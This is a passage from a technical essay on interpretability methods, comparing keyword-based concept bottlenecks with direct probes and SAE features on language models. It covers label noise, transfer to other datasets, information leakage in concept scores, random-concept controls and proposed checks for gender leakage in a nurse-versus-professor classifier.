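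In seven of the twelve cases in the ESG study, a direct probe with 100 labels reached the accuracy that the first concept vector had needed 1,000 labels to achieve. With 250 labels, it did so in nine. Hazenoot and colleagues did not rebuild the concept vectors with 100 labels, so the results do not show which method is better when both have so few.

Someone with few labels and a good description of the concept can also ask the model directly. In the ESG study, the models' yes-or-no answers used no training labels and still did better than the 100-label probe in four of the twelve cases. Asking is also attractive when the training data is ambiguous, because a question such as "Is this person a nurse?" does not depend on the training labels. Pythia-70M probably could not answer it reliably, but many current models could. Accuracy is therefore a reason to use a keyword bottleneck on a larger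 model only if the bottleneck does better than a direct question.

### Wrong labels

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that restricting a probe to SAE features did not help when up to half the training labels were flipped at random. The paper also looked at labels that were wrong from the start, using CoLA, a set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the CoLA labels they checked.

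One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. A classifier using only that feature was about as accurate on the majority-vote labels as a logistic regression on the full activation. The single-feature classifier was considerably more accurate on the sentences whose original label was apparently wrong, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. A probe with 128 features had an accuracy between the two on the apparently mislabeled sentences.

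Mistakes by human labellers, unlike random errors, may follow a pattern. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn that pattern, while a single feature for ungrammatical text may be unable to represent it. This is also how a keyword bottleneck is supposed to keep a probe from using gender in the biographies. Still, the researchers found that the full probe's disagreements with the labels also pointed to many of the mistakes.

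### Test texts that differ from the training texts

One task in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, detecting the phrase "living room", shows why SAE probes often generalised worse than direct probes to changed texts. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, even though its description covers it.

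To test whether irrelevant features were the problem, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by relevance on each of three tasks, and kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUC on two tasks, by 0.02 and 0.05. They concluded that the third task needed all eight features. The drop from the original to the changed texts was much larger than these gains, so most of the problem came from relevant features that did not generalise. A keyword vector built from the English phrase "living room" might fail on French text for the same reason.

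Selecting features from training data can also bring in an unintended signal. When the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the top SAE features responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A person writing a keyword list for the task would probably not include "full stop". An ordinary logistic regression picked up the same signal, so the SAE probe was no better or worse at avoiding it.

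Beaglehole and colleagues also tested whether directions learned from question answering could find hallucinations in other kinds of text. RFM vectors followed by linear regression reached 84.6%, and linear regression at both stages reached 84.0%. Combining layers mattered more than the type of vector, since linear regression on the best single layer scored 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%.

A trained concept layer can transfer very badly to a different dataset. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer tried to detect attributes such as gender and religion across four datasets. They compared concept activation vectors, trained on labelled texts, with a concept bottleneck model that learned its concepts and the main task together. For gender in the biographies dataset, the concept activation vectors had an F1 score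 of 0.91 and the bottleneck model 0.92 when trained on other biographies. When trained on a different dataset, their scores fell to 0.45 and 0.11, respectively.

The threshold probably explains part of this fall. If about half the biographies are of women, labelling all of them as women's would give an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.11 suggests that the detector almost never labels a biography as a woman's. The labels also mean different things in different datasets. A biography is about one person, whose gender shows in the pronouns, whereas a label on an online comment may record only that the comment mentions women. Keyword vectors are not fitted to a training dataset, but a classifier trained on their similarities would still have weights and a threshold that are.

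### Vectors built from word lists

Schröder and colleagues also tested vectors built from lists of words and phrases, without labelled texts. Their *bias subspace* method averages the embeddings of the terms for each group to get ê₁, ê₂ and so on, then subtracts the average over the groups:

aᵢ = êᵢ − (ê₁ + … + êₙ) / n

This is the keyword recipe with mean-centring, except that it builds each vector from several terms. The concept score is the dot product of aᵢ with the text's embedding, and the researchers measured its correlation with the labels.

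The correlations were slightly lower overall than those of the two methods that learned from labels, though some were about equal. The learned methods did best on groups that were common in the training data. The word lists did better on marginalised groups than on majority groups, and their performance did not depend on how often a group occurred in the training data. Schröder and colleagues give no F1 scores for the word lists because they had no straightforward way to choose a threshold. They considered none of the three methods convincing without further work.

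With two groups, as with two keywords, the centred vectors are exact opposites, with a₁ = (ê₁ − ê₂) / 2 = −a₂. If a comment mentions men and women equally and its embedding is roughly ê₁ + ê₂, its score is (|ê₁|² − |ê₂|²) / 2. This is close to zero when the two averages have similar lengths, so the comment looks like one that mentions neither group. Schröder and colleagues identify this as a weakness of the method. It matters less when each text belongs to only one class, as in the task with nurses and professors.

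Concepts correlated best with the labels in a dedicated embedding model from OpenAI and worst in decoder models such as Pythia. Schröder and colleagues attribute the embedding model's result to its longer vectors. Its training may also matter, since embedding models usually learn to place texts with similar meanings close together. Someone who wants keyword scores mainly for classification might get better results from an embedding model than from an ordinary language model.

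Counting words is a much weaker use of a keyword list. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the share of each sentence's tokens that matched a list of sixteen terms for the topic. For governance, it found only 7% of the relevant sentences, and its accuracy was 74.1%, one percentage point higher than that of always answering "no". A keyword vector could in principle recognise a sentence about board oversight that used none of the listed terms. Someone could test this by training a classifier on each sentence's similarity to the vectors for the sixteen terms, using the same sentences and labels as the direct probe.

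## Whether the concept scores mean what their names say

A keyword bottleneck has twenty named scores, each with a weight, while a direct probe on Pythia-70M has 512 unnamed weights. The names make the bottleneck easier to interpret only if a score such as "hospital" depends on whether the text is about hospitals and on little else.

### A "hospital" score that also carries gender

Suppose a biography's score for "hospital" is

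score = 0.4h + 0.05g

where h is 1 if the person works in a hospital and 0 otherwise, and g is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

| "Hospital" score | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a hospital | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Does not | 0.05 | −0.05 |

If the score for "hospital" is 0.4h + 0.05g, where h represents medical work and g represents gender, a cut-off of 0.2 separates hospital staff from everyone else without a mistake. Smaller differences in the score also reveal gender. If a second keyword, "clinic", has a score of 0.4h − 0.05g, the difference between the two scores is 0.1g. A classifier with a weight of 10 on "hospital" and −10 on "clinic" therefore outputs g and ignores medical work, but someone reading those weights would think that it separates hospital staff from clinic staff.

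*Leakage* is the information that concept scores carry beyond the concepts they are named after. If most hospital staff are women, then h alone gives some information about gender, and that part is not leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage about a label y as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c stands for the true concept values, ĉ for the scores, and H for the remaining uncertainty. To measure leakage about gender, replace y with g. In the example, if each row of the table has as many women as men, knowing h leaves one bit of uncertainty about gender and knowing the score as well leaves none. The score leaks one bit, the most it could.

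*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts on the list from leakage about the task label. In the ambiguous biographies, gender and the label coincide, so a score that leaks gender also leaks the label, and no measurement on those texts can distinguish the two kinds of leakage.

### Leakage in trained bottlenecks

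In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the concept scores may come to carry extra information because it helps predict the label. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained bottlenecks with only one concept each and compared each with a predictor that received the concept's true value.

| Error in the predicted grade | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
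|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single score named after one symptom predicted the grade almost as well as all ten scores did, and much better than the symptom itself could, so the score evidently contained information about the grade beyond that symptom.

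Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential and independent schemes free of this problem, since neither lets the label influence the concept scores. But a small leak remained in their own results, where the sequential model had a lower error than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and the same error for the tenth.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain where it comes from. They trained a sequential bottleneck to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore always false, and a classifier given only their true values would have been right half the time. The classifier given the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time.

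The probability assigned to "4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two images that are clearly not fours can lie at different distances from that boundary, and those distances preserve part of the layout of the data. In this case, the score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' position along the direction in which they varied most, and that position alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy.

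Keyword bottlenecks resemble the sequential scheme. The keyword vectors come from an already trained language model, so training on the biographies' labels cannot add gender information to them. But cosine similarity is a continuous number, and the classifier can use any small variation in it.

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse when training can adjust the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two held. A jointly trained bottleneck with only two of the concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of those two allow at most 0.875. Each of its two scores also weakly predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit to the bottleneck to absorb the third concept did not work reliably.

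### What leakage does to accuracy and correction

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez give an example much like "hospital" and "clinic" in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but a network can encode "cat" by making its probability for "fur" slightly higher than its probability for "tail", and "dog" by doing the reverse.

They compared *soft* bottlenecks, which pass on the probabilities, with *hard* ones, in which the label predictor accepts only yes-or-no values. These are their results on the bird photographs:

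| | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row has the best species accuracy but gets all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of photographs. That figure looks worse than it is, because a model that got each concept right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would also score 0.1%. The soft and hard models are also not perfectly comparable, because the soft ones used a linear label predictor and the hard ones used a small neural network.

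Havasi and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with true ones, as a user would when correcting a mistake. This helped the hard models and the soft independent model. The other soft models became less accurate, and they still made errors even when given every true concept, because each correction erased the leaked information along with the wrong value.

The two-keyword example shows how a correction can go wrong. A man who does not work in a hospital scores −0.05 on "hospital" and 0.05 on "clinic", so the classifier with weights 10 and −10 outputs −1. If a user decides that he does work in a hospital and raises the "hospital" score to 0.45, the output rises to 4, although no real biography in the example gets an output above 1.

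### Where the scores come from

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output, to check whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image. Their maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, under both joint and independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that concepts with similar predicted values often have similar maps. A map that looks right for one concept may be misleading, since the same pixels also affect the scores for other concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods may be ill-suited to bottlenecks, so the maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept experiment.

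On this point keyword bottlenecks have an advantage. The score of a mean-pooled text with n tokens is an exact sum of one term per token:

cos(x, c) = (ĉ · h₁ + … + ĉ · hₙ) / (n|x|)

where ĉ is the concept vector scaled to length 1 and hₜ is the activation at token t. A user can list the tokens that contribute most to "hospital" without any approximation. If "she" and "her" are near the top of the list, the score is carrying gender. If "ward" and "patients" are at the top, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because attention may have moved information about the pronouns to those tokens.

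### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on synthetic data whose concepts had nothing to do with the label. Unrounded scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected for unrelated concepts. The paper also ran the concept network repeatedly with random units switched off, to express uncertainty about each concept. Averaging the outputs of those runs let some leakage back in unless each output was rounded first.

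In the "hospital" example, rounding at 0.2 removes gender completely only if the scores have no noise. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 6.7% of the women who don't work in a hospital will score above 0.2, compared with 0.6% of the men. The errors then depend on gender, although the rounded scores carry much less information about it than the unrounded ones. A keyword bottleneck also has no obvious cut-off, since nobody has labelled the biographies for hospital work. One could use the median score, but Marks and colleagues report only continuous scores.

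The other proposals suit ambiguous data less well. Havasi and colleagues predict each concept from the earlier ones, which recovers the accuracy that hard models lose and lets the model account for facts like animals with scales not having fur. This method needs true concept labels. They also add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed concepts that the model learns. With ambiguous labels, the side channel has the same drawback as a residual connection.

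The side channel does give them a useful measure, the *completeness score*:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. C is 1 if the named concepts contain everything in the input x that helps predict the label, and 0 if they contain none of it. A low C suggests that the list of concepts lacks something important, and that training will push the soft scores to encode the missing information.

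Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage itself as the difference in loss between two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and another that also receives the scores. In simulations with 30 controlled levels of leakage, the estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, and gradient-boosted decision trees gave the most stable results. A few estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to noise and the limits of the estimator. So far, the method has been tested mainly on synthetic data. Applying it to "hospital" would require someone to read a few hundred biographies and mark which people work in a hospital.

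### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on practical grounds. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model is not much use if it cannot tell a reptile from other animals because its list lacks "scales". He proposes allowing *benign* leakage, which raises accuracy without spoiling the model's response to corrections. To get it, he suggests that training also minimise the label loss when every concept is set to its true value.

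He also argues that the charge of uninterpretability is hard to assess without an agreed measure of interpretability. And if the concept list is incomplete, he says, even a bottleneck without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This last claim seems to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the correct answer. If a classifier depends only on true concept values, those values fully explain its output, even when that output is wrong.

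His defence does not cover the case that people build keyword bottlenecks for. He considers it legitimate to worry that leakage helps a model learn shortcuts, but sets this aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks. For the nurses and professors, the shortcut is the problem, because the leakage that raises accuracy on the ambiguous set may be the gender signal itself.

### Random concepts

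A bottleneck can also be accurate when its concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of digit images with random planes and treated each plane as a concept that was true on one side and false on the other. They trained one network to predict these concepts and a second to predict from them whether the digit was odd or even, using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
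|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that saw all 784 pixels reached 99%. The soft column is what one would expect from the earlier argument about spans.

The hard column involves no leakage by the definition above, since the classifier receives only the concepts' true values. Its results show that meaningless concepts can themselves be predictive. The random planes were also similar to one another, because Mahinpei and colleagues drew every coefficient between 0 and 1. The perpendiculars to two planes therefore have a cosine of about 0.75, much like keyword vectors before mean-centring. Each plane roughly measures how much ink the digit contains. Zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens, which may be why a few planes did so well and why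 adding more soon stopped helping.

Image researchers have reported the same thing with actual words. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), whose first author also led the X-ray study, found that large sets of attributes written by a language model did almost no better than random words. The paper's method searches for a smaller set, and 32 attributes classified the 200 bird species almost as accurately as about 10,000 did. Roth and colleagues, in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), replaced the descriptions in CLIP's prompts with random words and characters and got similar gains. Their prompts still included the class name, so this is weaker evidence about bottlenecks.

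Twenty keywords are few compared with Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, so random words should do worse there. If noise is equal in all directions, the oracle's 93.0% accuracy corresponds to a profession signal roughly 1.48 times as strong as the noise. Random directions spanning 19 dimensions would keep about 19% of that signal, lowering the ratio to about 0.28 and accuracy to about 61%, compared with 83.3% for concept bottleneck probing. Random directions would also shrink the profession and gender signals by about the same factor on average, so the classifier would still rely more on gender.

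If that estimate is right, the keywords' meaning accounts for most of the method's success. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition in short texts using only the 20 directions along which activations vary most, which they had found with unrelated sentences from old books. Across three layers in each of three models, these probes were 63 to 77% accurate, compared with 69 to 92% for probes on the full activation. Vectors for arbitrary words may also lean towards these high-variance directions, in which case a random list of words would do better than estimated.

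### Counting the concepts that a classifier uses

Long concept lists let all the information through to the classifier, so a fair comparison of bottlenecks has to hold their size fixed. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) propose measuring size by the *number of effective concepts*, the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final classifier. A bottleneck with 5,000 concepts can still be readable and restrictive if each class depends on only five of them.

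With keywords, the number of effective concepts can depend on which weights are counted, because mean-centring allows equivalent sets of weights that can have different numbers of zeros. In the earlier three-keyword example, the weights (2, 0, 0) and (1, −1, −1.41) define the same classifier, but the first set gives one effective concept and the second gives three. A user would have to look for the sparsest equivalent set before counting.

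Sparse weights don't ensure that concept scores mean what their names say if training can adjust the scores. The jointly trained X-ray models had one effective concept each and still carried most of the information about the grade. Keyword vectors stay fixed, so having few effective concepts does limit how much information a classifier can use, but not what kind. A classifier that used only "nurse" would be easy to read, but much of its accuracy could come from whatever gender association that word has in the model.

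### Information that is present and information that is used

A concept score might explain the behaviour of two models, the small classifier and the language model underneath it. The classifier is built to use the scores, so its weights describe what it does, subject to the reservations above. For the language model, a score shows that an activation contains information about hospitals, but the model may never use that information.

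Even presence takes some proof, because a probe can memorise. A probe for parts of speech might learn a separate answer for every common word, with no help from any grammatical structure in the activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. They give each word a random but fixed label and train a second probe to predict it. Wang and colleagues, who apply the idea throughout training in two Pythia models, use the difference in accuracy as their measure:

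selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe reaches 95% on parts of speech and 80% on the random labels, most of its accuracy could come from memorising. A classifier with twenty inputs can memorise little, so a keyword bottleneck should do well on this test. It could still be using gender, which is a real pattern in the biographies and can be learned without memorising.

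Abdelwahab and colleagues use a control that resembles Hewitt and Liang's but provides weaker evidence. They shuffle the training labels, then test the probe against the true labels of new texts. Accuracy drops to about 50%, and they take this as evidence that the probe relies on something meaningful in the activations. But any classifier trained on shuffled labels will perform at chance on the true ones, even if it normally relies on a superficial cue such as punctuation. Hewitt and Liang's control is informative because its random labels are consistent, so a probe could succeed by memorising them.

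The stronger safeguard in *What are They Thinking?* is that a language model wrote its texts in pairs, one with the concept and one without, both following the structure of the same sentence from a book. Even so, a probe on averaged token embeddings, which contain no information about word order or context, detected ambition with 87% accuracy, so vocabulary was nearly enough to detect the concept, as it was for the nurses and professors. In stories of 32 sentences, where only two sentences expressed the concept, the activation at the latest word showed where those sentences were, but a running average no longer did. Long texts would probably dilute a mean-pooled keyword score in the same way.

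Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. According to Wang and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues (2021) used a linear probe to find a property's direction, removed it from the activations, and measured how much worse the model became at its own task. One could do this with the "hospital" vector and see whether Pythia gets worse at predicting words in medical text. A large drop in performance would show that the model depends on the direction, but not that the direction means "hospital", because removing it also removes anything else that points the same way.

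Wang and colleagues take a different approach that requires no removal. At many points in many texts they compute g, the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation. They then calculate the share of the gradients' squared length that falls within a concept's subspace, and compare it with a random subspace of the same dimension:

engagement = log₂ [share / (k / d)]

Here k is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the activation. For the nurse and professor keywords on Pythia-70M, k is 19 and d is 512, so a random subspace of that dimension would capture about 3.7% of the gradient. If the keywords' span captured 7.4%, the engagement would be 1. Wang and colleagues subtract the engagement of a control task and call the result *Concept Energy*.

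In Pythia-1B, 90% of the measurements from training step 64 onwards were above zero. For several concepts, including parts of speech, Concept Energy peaked early and then declined, while probe accuracy rose to a plateau. So the loss can become less sensitive to a concept without the concept becoming harder for a probe to read. A low value does not prove that the model doesn't use a concept, because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes and may be small because the model already predicts well. The subspaces also came from trained probes. Nobody seems to have computed the measure for keyword vectors, although this would need only the keywords, some ordinary text and a matching control.

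### Whether people understand the scores

Interpretability is supposed to benefit people, but none of these tests involves a person. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that instead of testing with people, the field usually measures three things: label accuracy, concept accuracy, and the improvement when someone supplies the correct concepts. Only the first can be measured for a keyword bottleneck, because the other two require true concept values, which the method was designed to do without.

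Koh and colleagues, and later Havasi and colleagues, only simulated test-time correction, so their results do not show whether a person would notice which score is wrong. There is little evidence from people, and neither the radiologist's review of ten X-rays nor the user study of SAE concept names measured whether the scores helped anyone predict or correct the classifier. Margeloiu and colleagues had already called for work that shows concepts to experts in 2021.

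An inexpensive experiment with the biographies could test whether the concept names help people predict the classifier's answers. One group would see each text with its twenty scores and the classifier's weights, a second would see the text with the direct probe's most influential words highlighted, and a third would see only the text. Everyone would guess the classifier's answer, including for male nurses and female professors. If the first group did no better than the third, the names would not be helping. The experiment should also record how often people who saw the scores were confident but wrong, since plausible names could make a classifier that relies on gender look trustworthy.

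### Checks for a keyword bottleneck

A user can learn a good deal without such an experiment. The most basic check is the random-keyword control, which Marks and colleagues did not run. The user puts twenty unrelated words, similar in length and frequency to the originals, through the same centring and training, then repeats this with perhaps ten different lists to see how much the results vary. The comparison needs texts where the signals disagree, and even a few dozen would help.

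Held-out keywords test whether the vectors represent a topic or only particular words. The user leaves "hospital" and "clinic" off the list, trains the classifier, and then builds vectors for them with the same average subtracted. If the classifier's combined direction represents medical work, it should have a clearly higher cosine similarity to those two vectors than to the vector for a left-out academic word such as "faculty". The user can also divide the list into two halves, each with five medical and five academic words, and train a classifier on each. The two classifiers should agree on most biographies. Agreement on the ambiguous set is only weak evidence that the vectors represent the topics, but disagreement there suggests that the results depend on which keywords were chosen.

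Removing a concept and retraining shows how much the classifier depends on it, but only if the user also recomputes the average from the remaining nineteen keywords. Any nineteen of the original scores determine the twentieth, so if the user only deletes the "nurse" score, a retrained classifier can reproduce its old predictions exactly, and "nurse" will look irrelevant. Setting the weight for "nurse" to zero without retraining isn't a reliable test either, because that weight is partly arbitrary. It is often more informative to remove a group of related words, such as "nurse", "patient" and "triage", because the classifier can use the others in place of any one of them.

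The most direct check for leakage is to train a new classifier to predict the unintended label, here gender, from the twenty scores. The training texts should be ones in which gender is not correlated with profession. Biographies of lawyers would work, and a program could label them by their pronouns. The new classifier could predict gender much more accurately than the 60.1% that Marks and colleagues report for the profession classifier on Pythia.

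If gender accuracy stays near 50%, a linear classifier on these scores has little gender information to use, at least for texts like the ones tested. If it reaches 90%, the profession classifier might be using gender. To check, the user can swap "he" with "she", along with the other gendered words, so that the two versions of each biography differ only in those words, and then see which scores move and whether the prediction changes. In the example at the start of this discussion, the swap would lower a female hospital worker's "hospital" score from 0.45 to 0.35 and raise her "clinic" score by the same amount.

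The swap needs no labels, and it works even when every nurse in the data is a woman. Like deleting gendered words, it works only when the signal is known and particular words convey it. For other signals, the remaining checks are the token contributions and the random lists.
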